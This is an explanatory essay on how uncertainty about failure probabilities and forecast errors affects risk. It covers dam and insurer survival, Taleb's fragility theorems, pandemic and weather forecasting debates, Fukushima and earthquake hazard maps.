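By contrast, uncertainty about the yearly failure probability raises the chance that a single system lasts a long time. A dam has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years (0.999 to the power of 1,000) if its yearly failure probability is known to be 0.001. If, as before, the probability is 0.0001 with 90 per cent confidence and 0.0091 otherwise, the chance is 81 per cent, nearly all of it from the case in which the probability is 0.0001.

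In the first year, the dam is equally likely to fail in both cases. The cases differ later because each year without a failure is evidence that the dam is sound. After a century without failure, the probability that it is flawed has fallen from 10 per cent to 4.3 per cent. The chance of failure in the following year has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,050, although the dam is no stronger than before.

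Strigini and Wright (2014) proved a general version of this result in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*. They counted demands, the occasions on which a safety system has to work, but the mathematics is the same for years. If the average annual failure probability is m, the chance of surviving t years is lowest, at (1 − m)ᵗ, when the probability is known to be exactly m. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because (1 − p)ᵗ is convex in p. The chance is highest, at 1 − m, when the system has a probability m of being certain to fail in the first year and otherwise never fails. If a dam's average annual failure probability is 0.001, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is therefore between 37 and 99.9 per cent.

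They mainly had in mind safety-critical software, whose failure probability may be tiny or, as with the first Ariane 5 rocket, equal to 1. They show that the average can be a poor guide to which system is safer. A system with a known failure probability of 0.0001 per demand has a 90.5 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 demands. A system whose average is 0.01, a hundred times higher, has an almost 99 per cent chance if one copy in a hundred always fails and the rest almost never do.

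The result also means that an expert who estimates the average correctly but is too sure of it will underestimate the chance of survival. This error is on the safe side, contrary to the common worry about overconfident experts. An expert who is too unsure of the average will overestimate the chance of survival. Strigini and Wright imagine a regulator who agrees on an average with a manufacturer and then, out of caution, insists on wide error bars around it, which raises the predicted chance of survival.

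The theorem applies when a single unknown number describes the system's chance of failure, this number does not change over time, and the first failure ends the system's service. If people rebuild the same dam after every failure, the expected number of failures in t years is mt, however uncertain the failure rate is. With a thousand such dams over 1,000 years, about 1,000 failures are expected whether all the dams have the same failure rate or 100 are flawed and 900 are sound. In the second case, about 910 of the failures happen at the flawed dams.

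The theorem also does not apply to redundant systems. Strigini and Wright show that for two redundant components, using the average is sure to be pessimistic only if the pair's chance of surviving is never above roughly 60 per cent, a condition that most useful systems do not meet. Suppose engineers repair any single failure of the two backup pumps within the year. If the failure probability is known to be 0.001, the chance that both pumps fail in the same year at some point in 1,000 years is 0.1 per cent. With the shared doubt, it is 0.8 per cent.

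### When the average rises as well

Strigini and Wright hold the average failure probability fixed, but uncertainty about a stressor's spread usually raises it, by a factor of 2.3 in the earlier sea wall example. Over a long period, the higher average makes a flood more likely, while the survival effect makes it less likely. The table gives the chance of at least one flood. The middle column shows the effect of the higher average alone by treating it as the known yearly probability.

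| Years | Standard deviation known to be 0.5 m | Yearly probability known to be 1 in 318 | Standard deviation 0.4 or 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| 100 | 12.6% | 27.1% | 23.6% |
| 500 | 49.1% | 79.3% | 49.9% |
| 1,000 | 74.1% | 95.7% | 54.1% |

Uncertainty about the standard deviation nearly doubles the chance of a flood over a century. The two effects cancel after a little over 500 years. Beyond that, the town is more likely to have stayed dry than if the standard deviation were known to be 0.5 metres, because it has an even chance of facing the calmer sea. But few walls stand unchanged for that long, and the sea's statistics are unlikely to stay the same, so over realistic lifetimes the higher average chance of a flood matters more.

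Uncertainty makes two systems more likely to fail together because it raises each one's average probability of failure and because both may share the same error. Suppose two towns on separate coasts build the same wall, assuming a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, when the true value is equally likely to be 0.4 on both coasts or 0.6 on both. The engineers calculate that both towns will flood in the same year once in 549,000 years. Averaged over the two possible values, this happens once in 52,000 years, or 10.6 times as often. The higher average probability of flooding in each town accounts for a factor of 5.4 (2.33 squared, because there are two towns), and the shared error accounts for the remaining factor of 1.9.

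### Pooled records

Companies that pool their loss records also share the errors in them. Gerrard and Tsanakas examined the effect on two insurers with independent, exponentially distributed losses, using their formula for the expected failure frequency. If each insurer has ten past losses and aims at a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, its expected failure rate is 1.42 per cent. If they pool their records, each sets its capital from 20 losses and the expected rate falls to 0.91 per cent.

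Pooling also links their failures, because an unusually mild shared record leaves both companies short of capital. If one fails, the other has a 2.2 per cent chance of failing, compared with 1.4 per cent without pooling. The chance that both fail is about 1 in 4,900 with or without pooling, because each company's lower failure rate exactly offsets the stronger link. Gerrard and Tsanakas prove that pooling never raises this chance in their example, and lowers it when two companies with the same target have records of different lengths. If one record has ten losses and the other 100, pooling halves the chance that both companies fail.

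They still advise examining such arrangements for systemic risk, the danger that many companies fail together. They call their example somewhat contrived for insurance, since companies rarely have independent losses that follow the same distribution. The example fits banks better, as they pool data on operational losses, such as those from fraud or failed systems.

Pooling can raise the chance of joint failure when the companies correct for their short records by setting capital from the predictive distribution. Each company then fails in exactly 0.5 per cent of years, with or without pooling, so a regulator who looks at the companies one by one would see no difference. Without pooling, both fail together once in 40,000 years. With a pooled record of 20 losses, they fail together about once in 13,100 years, which is about three times as often. Pooling also lets the companies hold less capital,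 because the margin they need for parameter uncertainty falls from 32 per cent to 14.5 per cent.

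## Forecast errors that pass through a curved response

A finance ministry forecasts unemployment because its budget depends on it, and a hospital forecasts infections to keep enough beds ready. If the budget or the number of beds needed responds more than proportionally to unemployment or infections, plans based on the forecasts will be too optimistic on average, even if the forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low.

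Taleb and Douady give the example of a government that expects unemployment to average 9 per cent over the next three years. From this, its models project a deficit of 200 billion in the local currency. But unemployment over such periods has typically varied by 1 percentage point, so they also calculate the budget balance at 8 and 10 per cent.

| Unemployment | Budget balance (billions) | Difference from the forecast |
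|---|---|---|
| 8% | −75 | +125 |
| 9% | −200 | 0 |
| 10% | −550 | −350 |

If unemployment rates of 8 and 10 per cent are equally likely, the average balance is −312.5 billion, which is 112.5 billion worse than the forecast. The mistake is to put the average rate into the model instead of averaging the model's results over the possible rates. The unemployment forecast is sound, and the model may be exactly right at every rate.

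The balance is a concave function of unemployment, because each extra point of unemployment lowers it by more than the last. Taleb and Douady call it convex, but *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, an appendix to Taleb's book *Antifragile*, repeats the example and correctly calls it concave.

The result doesn't depend on unemployment taking only two values. Suppose it follows a normal distribution around 9 per cent, with an average deviation of 1 point, and that the balance improves by 125 billion for each point below 9 and worsens by 350 billion for each point above. The average balance is again −312.5 billion. The deficit still has an even chance of being below 200 billion, so the forecast is a fair guess at the typical outcome. But the deficit has a 25 per cent chance of exceeding 500 billion and a 1 in 18 chance of exceeding 900 billion.

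### The bias and the missed tail

Taleb and Douady separate two effects of ignoring the uncertainty. Write α for the uncertain input, here unemployment, and B(α) for the outcome it produces. The bias in the average is

ω_A = average of B(α) − B(average of α),

which is −112.5 billion in the example. The missed part of the tail, ω_B, is their "missed fragility", the same kind of difference restricted to outcomes worse than some level K.

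They write ω_A and ω_B as integrals of a function f(x | α). If f were an ordinary probability density, ω_A would always be zero, because every density has a total area of 1. For ω_A, f therefore has to include the size of the outcome as well as its probability, while either version makes sense for ω_B.

Suppose the government can't borrow more than 500 billion, and would reach that limit at 10 per cent unemployment. If unemployment is certain to be 9 per cent, the chance of reaching the limit is zero. If it is equally likely to be 8 or 10 per cent, the chance is one half, even though the average forecast is still 9 per cent.

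A forecast can get the average right and still miss the tail. If each point of unemployment changed the balance by 237.5 billion in either direction, the response would be a straight line and the average balance would be −200 billion. The deficit would still have an even chance of reaching 437.5 billion. In the original example, the curved response raises the deficit in the bad case to 550 billion.

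Neither effect matters much to someone whose losses are capped at a known amount. Taleb and Douady give the example of an insured house, whose owner loses at most the deductible as long as the insurer is sound.

The appendix to *Antifragile* applies the argument to David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which recommends that a country specialise in what it produces relatively cheaply, such as wine. Ricardo treated the price of wine as fixed. According to Taleb, a specialised country would lose more from a 40 per cent fall in the price than it would gain from an equal rise, because it can't easily move its resources into another trade. Taleb still thinks Ricardo was ultimately right, provided that countries specialise slowly, through trial and error.

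### Fragility inherited from a stressor

Nobody has a record of how often a particular coffee cup breaks, so it is easier to measure how the cup responds to knocks and then work out what happens when the knocks vary more. For a stressor X and an outcome Y = g(X), Taleb and Douady define the *inherited fragility* of Y as the rate at which Y's tail beyond a threshold grows as the spread of X grows.

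Their *fragility transfer theorem* gives the condition under which a response makes the outcome more fragile than the stressor, with each measured by V, the growth of the tail per unit of a variable's own spread. As before, low values are harmful, K is the threshold and Ω is the centre. The theorem assumes that

- g is smooth enough to have a second derivative g″, leaves the centre where it is, and rises everywhere below it
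- more spread makes it more likely that X falls below any given level on the harmful side.

Y is then more fragile at g(K) than X is at K if, and only if,

∫ H(x) g″(x) dx < 0,

where the integral runs over the harmful side, from minus infinity to Ω. The second derivative g″ is negative wherever the response is concave. The weight H(x) determines how much curvature at x matters.

H comes from option prices. A put with strike x pays the amount by which X falls below x. The first ratio is this put's sensitivity to the spread divided by that of a put with its strike at the centre. The second is the same ratio for puts that pay only if X ends below K. H(x) is the second ratio minus the first.

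For a normal stressor the weight has a simple form. Let t be the distance of x from the centre and k the distance of the threshold, both in standard deviations. Between the centre and the threshold,

H = 1 − kt/(1 + k²) − exp(−t²/2).

Beyond the threshold, H shrinks in proportion to exp(−t²/2). To see what this means, imagine a building with a threshold three standard deviations out. Its damage grows in proportion to the stress up to some point, and twice as fast from there on. The table shows how much this bend raises the building's fragility compared with a straight-line response. (The theorem needs a smooth curve, but a slightly rounded bend gives practically the same figures.)

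| Distance of the bend from the centre (standard deviations) | Change in fragility at three standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2% |
| 1 | +6% |
| 1.5 | +17% |
| 2 | +23% |
| 2.5 | +20% |
| 3 | +9% |
| 4 | +0.3% |

A bend in the response increases all the damage beyond it. If the bend lies close to the centre of the distribution, it increases ordinary damage along with extreme damage, so the tail hardly grows relative to the usual spread. If it lies far beyond the threshold, it affects only the rarest events. A bend at two standard deviations increases damage throughout the tail beyond the threshold while leaving most ordinary damage unchanged. Concavity around the threshold, especially just short of it, therefore adds most to a system's fragility.

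The *fragility exacerbation theorem* states that if K lies at or beyond a certain level Θ on the harmful side, the weight H is positive from K outwards and for some distance back towards the centre. If the response is straight near the centre and concave wherever H is positive, the outcome is certain to be more fragile than the stressor. For a normal stressor, Θ lies 1.585 standard deviations out, where V returns to 1. H is positive beyond about 1.03 standard deviations when K is at two, and beyond about 0.67 when K is at three.

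Taleb and Douady summarise their result as saying that a response inherits fragility if and only if it is concave on the harmful side. The theorem is more selective, since concavity close to the centre is slightly protective. It also doesn't measure the bias. If the budget balance follows two straight lines that meet at 9 per cent unemployment, the harmful side is straight, so the deficit is no more fragile by this measure than unemployment is. The bias of 112.5 billion arises because the two lines have different slopes.

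The method is useful in practice because a planner can check the shape of the response without knowing the distribution of the stressor. Taleb and Douady compare it to an inaccurate ruler, which can't measure a child's height but can show whether the child is growing. How much harm the curvature causes still depends on the size of the forecast errors.

### One day in forty years

In the deficit example, the typical error was known to be 1 percentage point. Taleb argued in his 2009 "fourth quadrant" paper that for many economic variables nobody can estimate the typical error, because it depends on a few extreme observations. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, the evidence included daily prices for 38 traded variables. These variables had power-law tails, with rare events that were less frequent than under a normal distribution but much more severe.

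*How Fat Are the Fat Tails?*, Taleb's later note for the website Edge, gives the size of the data set as 20 million observations. The one-day crash of October 1987 accounted for 80 per cent of the kurtosis in the American stock market. Kurtosis averages the fourth powers of the deviations, so one large move can dominate it. In about 40 years of trading (10,000 days), a single day 20 standard deviations from the average adds 20⁴/10,000 = 16 to the kurtosis, while the total for a normal distribution is 3. Because one day can change the result this much, an estimate from one period is a poor guide to the next.

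The paper's title comes from a classification of decisions by payoff and randomness. *Simple* payoffs depend only on whether an event happens, while *complex* payoffs also depend on its size. Randomness has either thin or fat tails. Of the four combinations, the fourth quadrant is the one with complex payoffs and fat tails. Taleb's abstract concludes that the role of extreme events cannot be computed in this quadrant and that decisions should depend on how large and how computable the forecast error is.

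A power law illustrates why the size of a loss is much harder to forecast than whether it occurs. Suppose an insurer estimates the exponent at 1.5 when it is really 1.2, and covers the part of any loss above ten times the minimum. The chance of a payout is then twice the insurer's estimate, and the expected payout is five times the estimate because the losses above the threshold are also larger on average.

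Taleb enclosed the paper with his 2011 testimony to the US House of Representatives, *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects of the Office of Financial Research*, in which he said that predicting financial risks had "only worked on computers so far". That claim is stronger than his evidence supports. The data show that past extremes are a poor guide to the size of future ones in fat-tailed markets, so large losses can't be forecast precisely, but rough bounds may still be possible.

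### The dispute over pandemic forecasts

The *International Journal of Forecasting* organised a debate on the subject in 2020, after forecasts of Covid-19 had missed badly. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argued one side in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, and Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) argued the other in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*.

Taleb, the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo start from the way an epidemic multiplies. If infections grow at an average rate r, then after a time t they number

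X = X₀ exp(rt),

where X₀ is the starting number. Suppose the forecast rate is 0.2 a day. Infections then multiply by 403 in 30 days. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the average multiple is 4,062, about ten times as large. Over 10 days the same doubt raises the average by only 54 per cent, so the bias grows quickly with the length of the forecast.

The tail also gets heavier. If the growth rate r follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, which is thin-tailed, the probability that infections exceed x times their starting number after time t is x^(−λ/t). This is a power law, and doubling the length of the forecast halves its exponent. Taleb and colleagues drew a million values of r with λ equal to one half and calculated exp(r) for each. The kurtosis was 9 for the growth rates and about a million for the values of exp(r).

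Real epidemics can't follow this curve for long. In a city of a million people, 1,000 initial infections would grow to 403,000 in 30 days at a rate of 0.2 a day, but at 0.3 they would exceed the population. If the total is capped at one million, uncertainty about the rate raises the average by only 26 per cent. The upward bias is therefore largest in the early stages, before immunity and changes in behaviour slow the spread.

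*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) supports the claim about fat tails with data on 72 pandemics from the past 2,500 years, each of which killed more than 1,000 people. The estimated tail exponent is below 1, which would make the average death toll infinite. Taleb and colleagues suggest treating any variable with an exponent of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice, because its sample average converges too slowly. They calculate that with an exponent of about 1.13, it would take 10¹⁴ observations to get an average as reliable as one from 30 normally distributed observations.

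They conclude that forecasting a single number is a mistake. In their example distribution, 85 per cent of outcomes fall below the average, so a forecast of the average will usually look too pessimistic. In their view, people who mocked the missed forecasts made the same mistake as the forecasters, because one outcome gives almost no information about the average of such a distribution.

Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, and the statisticians Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner blame how the forecasters worked more than the subject. The causes they list include poor data, wrong assumptions, estimates highly sensitive to those assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting. They think forecasting is unlikely to disappear and that some of its problems can be fixed. Among other remedies, they recommend carefully modeling the whole predictive distribution instead of concentrating on point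 estimates.

The two sides therefore agree about point forecasts but disagree about what to do while the uncertainty lasts. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis wants more reliable information before governments take decisions worth billions, and finds the forecasts too pessimistic. Taleb and colleagues argue, as in the 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, that more uncertainty calls for more caution. They compare this to a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill and gets off the plane while that is still possible.

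Taleb and colleagues limit this rule to risks that multiply and threaten a whole society. They also object to comparisons with everyday dangers. Ioannidis had compared the daily risk of death from Covid-19 for people under 65, in many of the worst-hit places, to the risk from a daily drive. They reply that, unlike car accidents, Covid-19 is contagious, so a risk that is small for one person can still be very large for a country.

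Ioannidis and colleagues called the list of 72 pandemics a biased selection, since tens of millions of small outbreaks must have died out. Taleb and colleagues answer that studying extremes means selecting large events on purpose. They also took nine random samples of 30 pandemics from the list, and the estimated exponent barely changed. Both groups can be right, because the small outbreaks don't affect how deaths are distributed among large pandemics but greatly affect the chance that a new outbreak becomes one. If there were ten million outbreaks and 72 of them reached 1,000 deaths, that chance was about 7 in a million. Covid-19 had passed 1,000 deaths before Ioannidis argued for better data in March 2020, so by then the distribution for large pandemics was the relevant one.

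The argument for early action is strongest when the action has few downsides. Taleb and colleagues recommend border checks, masks and limits on gatherings that spread the disease to many people at once. They accept that lockdowns can do lasting damage, and regard them as the result of neglecting these earlier measures. Because lockdowns have large and uncertain downsides of their own, the asymmetry in the disease's risk can't by itself settle whether to impose one.

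Forecasts are also hard to judge afterwards because people respond to them. Taleb and colleagues cite a warning by Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious-disease expert, that daily infections could reach 100,000, and they interpret it as a signal of what might happen if nobody acted. Interpreting forecasts this way weakens the charge that they were too pessimistic, but it also makes them harder to prove wrong.

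Evaluations published in 2024 support parts of both cases. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* compared the models collected by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with two simple rules. About two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same, and a third did worse than extending a straight line. The models' errors grew as the pandemic went on.

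*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined about 9.7 million forecasts by 24 teams, which gave ranges as well as single numbers and looked only one to four weeks ahead. A 95 per cent range should contain the actual figure 19 times out of 20, but during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the ranges contained it less than half the time. They failed most when growth was fastest.

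The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) had expected as much. In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, he agreed with Taleb that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard". Taleb and colleagues thought the problem was worse, because a distribution built from past frequencies leaves out extremes that nobody has yet observed.

### Forecasts that give a whole distribution

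Weather forecasting is a much better test than pandemics, because forecasters can check their predictions against results every day at thousands of places. Weather services run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a set of runs called an *ensemble*. They use the share of runs in which the temperature passes 35 degrees as the probability that it will.

A forecast is *calibrated* if events that it gives a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, showed that a forecast can pass the usual checks of calibration and still be wrong about extremes. In one example, a forecaster knows the true distribution but mixes it in equal parts with a copy shifted by one standard deviation, up or down at random. The errors cancel in the usual check but not in the tail. For a value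 more than three standard deviations above the average, the forecaster's probability averages 1 in 157, while the true probability is 1 in 740.

Their own definition, *tail calibration*, has two parts. Let Y be the outcome and F the forecast distribution, so that 1 − F(t) is the forecast probability of passing a high level t. The *occurrence ratio*,

P(Y > t) / average of [1 − F(t)],

should approach 1 as t moves into the far tail. The second part concerns severity. Among the cases in which Y does pass t, the sizes of the excesses should match the forecast's own distribution of excesses, so that a tenth of them fall in its top tenth, for example.

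Forecasters need to check both the probability of passing a level and the size of the loss beyond it. Suppose that losses are exponential with a scale that varies from case to case, and that a forecaster who doesn't know the right scale draws one at random from the same range. The forecast probability of passing any level is then correct on average, but when a large loss comes, the forecast of its size is much too low. This happens because large losses come mostly from cases with a large scale, and the forecaster's scale is unrelated to the true one.

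Allen and colleagues tested four methods on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. The raw ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was badly calibrated in the tail, and more so at higher rainfall levels. A common statistical correction based on the logistic distribution made the forecasts reliable overall but left their tails too light. The same correction with a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution did well both overall and in the tail, although formal tests still found faults at some levels. The logistic version was about 1 per cent better than the GEV version on the usual average score, so a service that chose by that score would have picked the method that understated the chance of heavy rain.

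More flexible models don't remove the problem. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) fitted three kinds of model to wind forecasts for 124 British stations, from a simple formula to neural networks. All three gave poorly calibrated forecasts in the tail, which began at 12.5 metres per second, a speed exceeded about one time in 40.

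They then changed the training to penalise errors in the tail. For the simple model, this improved tail calibration by 65 per cent but made overall calibration 187 per cent worse. A milder change, which gave extra weight to high winds in the usual score, improved tail calibration by 45 per cent and made overall calibration 14 per cent worse. Its average score fell by only 0.1 per cent. Fitting the middle of the distribution competed with fitting the tail, at least for models of the wrong form.

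The hardest events to forecast are those with no precedent in the record. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared forecasts of record heat over land in 2022 from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and from ensembles produced by the AI models WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. They counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than any in the same place, month and hour from 1979 to 2017.

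| Ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead | Records hotter than every run |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The physics-based ensemble understated the frequency of moderately hot conditions (the top tenth) by a smaller margin, with a ratio of 1.14, and its error grew as the threshold became more extreme. The statistical correction, which assumes a normal distribution, forecast too many records. The AI models came close to the right frequency throughout. Their lead was smaller at 5,778 weather stations, where they missed 50 to 52 per cent of records entirely and the physics-based ensemble missed 62 to 63 per cent.

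Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that AI models forecast record-breaking weather less accurately than a physics-based model, but the AI models they used give a single forecast. Such a model, when trained to minimise squared error, learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which will nearly always lie below a record. The comparison therefore penalised the AI models for the same limitation that Taleb and colleagues saw in point forecasts of deaths.

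Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, measured how far each new record exceeded the old one, in standard deviations of the yearly extremes. On a score that counts both misses and false alarms, four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one on heat two days ahead, by 18 to 34 per cent at the old record and by 55 to 62 per cent at two standard deviations beyond it. Results for wind were mixed, and one AI model was worse than the physics-based ensemble at every distance.

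Forecasts with better scores still gave inaccurate probabilities. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the physics-based ensemble forecast extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Two AI models forecast it more than twice as often as it occurred, and the other two about two-thirds as often. For WeatherNext 2, about 99 per cent of the improvement at the old record came from giving lower probabilities to heat that didn't happen. On the days when records fell, its forecasts were slightly worse than the physics-based ones.

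The physics-based ensemble forecast too few records in one study and far too much extreme heat in the other. The studies used different grids, looked at different distances into the tail, and checked the forecasts against different estimates of the actual weather. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the starting conditions of ECMWF's own operational forecasts, while Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Wessel and colleagues counted about 796,000 records in the operational starting conditions and 623,000 in ERA5, but only 317,000 appeared in both.

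Data also become scarce quickly beyond the old heat record. Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 cases at two standard deviations beyond it in a year of worldwide data, and some of those may have come from the same heatwave.

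## Structures that met more stress than they were designed for

Designers of nuclear plants and sea walls get almost no feedback on their probability estimates, because stress should pass the design level only once in hundreds or thousands of years. A weather service, by comparison, can check its probabilities against thousands of outcomes a year. The evidence on how often stress passes the threshold, and on whether the structure then fails, comes from the few structures that met more stress than their designers had planned for.

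### Five exceedances at Japanese nuclear plants

Japanese engineers design each nuclear plant to withstand a specified level of earthquake shaking, called the *design ground motion*. In May 2014, the Fukui District Court ruled against Kansai Electric Power, which wanted to restart two reactors at its Ohi plant. One of the court's reasons was that earthquakes had exceeded the design ground motion five times in less than ten years, at four plants, in a country with fewer than 20 nuclear sites. The judgment, published by Courts of Japan, lists the five cases, and the count is correct.

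| Date | Earthquake | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2005 | Off Miyagi | Onagawa |
| 25 March 2007 | Noto Peninsula | Shika |
| 16 July 2007 | Niigata-Chuetsu-oki | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa |
| 11 March 2011 | Tohoku | Fukushima Daiichi |
| 11 March 2011 | Tohoku | Onagawa |

Twenty sites over ten years make 200 site-years, so there was at least one exceedance per 40 site-years. If each plant had had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an exceedance per year, the expected number would have been 0.2, and the chance of four or more separate earthquakes causing exceedances would have been about 1 in 18,000. The court's period starts with the first exceedance, which exaggerates the rate. But even if the same sites had had no exceedances in the previous 20 years, the rate would still be one per 120 site-years.

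These rates can't be compared with a nominal probability, because the design motions were not quantiles of a distribution. Kansai surveyed the faults around Ohi and selected earthquakes they might produce. It then varied features such as the depth and angle of each fault in the unfavourable direction and arrived at a design motion of 700 gals. Kansai told the court that a stronger motion at Ohi was practically impossible.

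Kansai also argued that the five cases were irrelevant to Ohi. Three of the exceedances came from earthquakes at the boundary between tectonic plates, while the threat to Ohi comes from inland faults. Kansai had taken the other two into account when it set its own figure. The figures for the first three plants also dated from guidelines that the government replaced in 2006. The court replied that the earlier designers had used the best knowledge of their time too and had still been wrong. Kansai's argument about the old guidelines doesn't apply to the two exceedances of 2011, but the different type of earthquake is a good reason to expect a different error rate.

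In July 2018 a high court overturned the Ohi ruling and found that Kansai had not underestimated the possible earthquake (The Japan Times, 2018). But in December 2020 the Osaka District Court reached the opposite conclusion in another case about the same reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Japanese court rejects safety approval of Ohi units*.

### The wave at Fukushima Daiichi

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 caused the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi. The record of what the plant's operator, TEPCO, had expected is unusually complete, and a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out the estimates.

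| Estimate | Height of the tsunami at the plant |
|---|---|
| Original design | 3.1 m |
| TEPCO's reassessment, 2009 | 6.1 m |
| TEPCO's trial calculation, 2007–2009 | about 15 m |
| Actual wave, March 2011 | similar to the trial calculation |

The original figure of 3.1 metres was the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. The designers had no records of large local tsunamis at the site, and they took this as support for the figure. They added no margin to the highest level on record, whereas even the old Dutch rule for dikes had added half a metre.

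TEPCO calculated the 2009 figure with a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published in 2002. The method assumed that no earthquake along the Japan Trench off Fukushima would generate a tsunami. TEPCO responded to the new figure by raising the motors of some cooling pumps but did nothing to keep water out of the emergency diesel generators.

The trial calculation, often dated to 2008, dropped that assumption. It placed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima, as a government research body had proposed in 2002, and showed water flooding the main buildings. TEPCO and the regulator wanted further study, and TEPCO and other utilities asked the engineers' society to review the models. The review was still under way when the tsunami struck, and neither TEPCO nor the regulator had arranged any protection in the meantime.

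TEPCO had reason to act on the trial calculation even if it thought the calculation was probably wrong. Suppose it had given the calculation only a 10 per cent chance of being right, and that under the calculation's assumptions such a wave would come once in 1,000 years. The yearly chance of the wave would then have been at least 1 in 10,000, the frequency the Dutch used to set their coastal protection levels. Averaging the two models' wave heights, weighted by their probabilities, would have given about 7 metres, and a wall of that height would not have stopped the wave in the trial calculation.

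Fukushima is an example of model error, but not of the unbiased uncertainty in Taleb and Douady's argument, because all the official estimates were too low. The IAEA describes a general assumption in Japan that the plants were safe, which discouraged people from questioning the estimates.

### The dispute over earthquake hazard maps

A *hazard map* shows how strongly the ground may shake in each place over a stated period. Most mapmakers use *probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*. They consider all the earthquakes that could affect a site, estimate how often each occurs and how strongly it would shake the ground there, and combine the probabilities. Building codes depend on the results.

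*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) points out that the 2010 map of Japan gave the Tohoku area less than a 0.1 per cent chance in 30 years of shaking at a level called "6-lower", or less than once in 30,000 years. Shaking at that level happened within two years. The mapmakers had expected earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 8 there because they assumed that different segments of the trench would not break together, but five segments broke at once in a magnitude 9 earthquake.

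Seismologists had mistaken the largest earthquake on record in each trench for the largest possible one. Earthquakes of magnitude 9 occur less than once a decade worldwide, and seismologists have been able to measure them reliably only since about 1950. The ones known in 1980 had all occurred where a young tectonic plate was sinking quickly beneath another, so the assumption seemed well founded for the old plate off Tohoku. The pattern disappeared after the Sumatra earthquake of 2004 and better data on plate movements, but the Japanese map did not yet reflect this.

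Stein and colleagues list bad physics, bad assumptions, bad data and bad luck as causes of such failures. Luck is hard to exclude because an event with a low probability on a map can still happen, but they argue that there have been too many surprises for luck to explain. The fault behind the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, which killed more than 80,000 people, had been rated low-hazard. In Christchurch, New Zealand, the shaking of February 2011 was much stronger than the map predicted for the next 10,000 years. They admit that their evidence is biased against the maps because it starts from large earthquakes that did happen.

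In *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) responded to a 2011 opinion piece by Stein and colleagues. That piece repeated Geller's complaint that the earthquakes that had killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 struck places with a relatively low probability on the hazard map, and his conclusion that the map and its methods should be discarded. Hanks and colleagues replied that this confuses observations of where earthquakes occur with calculations of how strongly the ground will shake.

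The complaint is also weak because most of the places that shake strongly can be in low-hazard areas even when the map is exactly right. Suppose a tenth of a country has a 30 per cent chance of strong shaking over some period and the rest has a 5 per cent chance. Then 60 per cent of the places that shake strongly will be in the low-hazard area, because it is nine times larger.

Exceedances also have to be counted against the number of places where they could have happened. The usual assumption is that if shaking of a given strength comes on average every T years, the probability of at least one occurrence in t years is

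p = 1 − exp(−t/T).

With a return period T of 475 years, the chance of exceeding the design level at least once is 10 per cent in 50 years and 41 per cent in 250. If 1,000 distant towns all build to the 475-year level, about two of them should experience stress above it every year. This would happen even if the hazard map were perfect, so a list of those towns would not by itself show that the map was wrong.

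The natural test is therefore to compare p with the share of sites where shaking exceeded the mapped level. Stein, Spencer and Brooks (2015) explain in *Metrics for Assessing Earthquake-Hazard Map Performance* why this test is often weak. Records usually cover a small part of the return period, and one earthquake shakes many neighbouring sites. For example, if only one large earthquake could shake 100 sites beyond their 10 per cent level, and the map is correct, there is a 90 per cent chance that no site exceeds its level over 50 years and a 10 per cent chance that all 100 do. The average is ten, but neither outcome is much evidence for or against the map.

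Stein, Spencer and Brooks also note that mapmakers usually redraw a map after a surprise, which makes little sense if they believe the event was only bad luck. They compare this to a coin that lands heads four times in a row. Observers who trust the coin will still think it is fair, but they may change their minds if a magician is tossing it. A small prior doubt can be enough. Suppose a Tohoku resident in 2010 had thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the map was wrong and that the true probability of such shaking was 1 per cent over two years. After the earthquake, the resident should have put the chance that the map was wrong at about 60 per cent. This reasoning is valid only for a place chosen beforehand, not for one chosen because an earthquake struck it.

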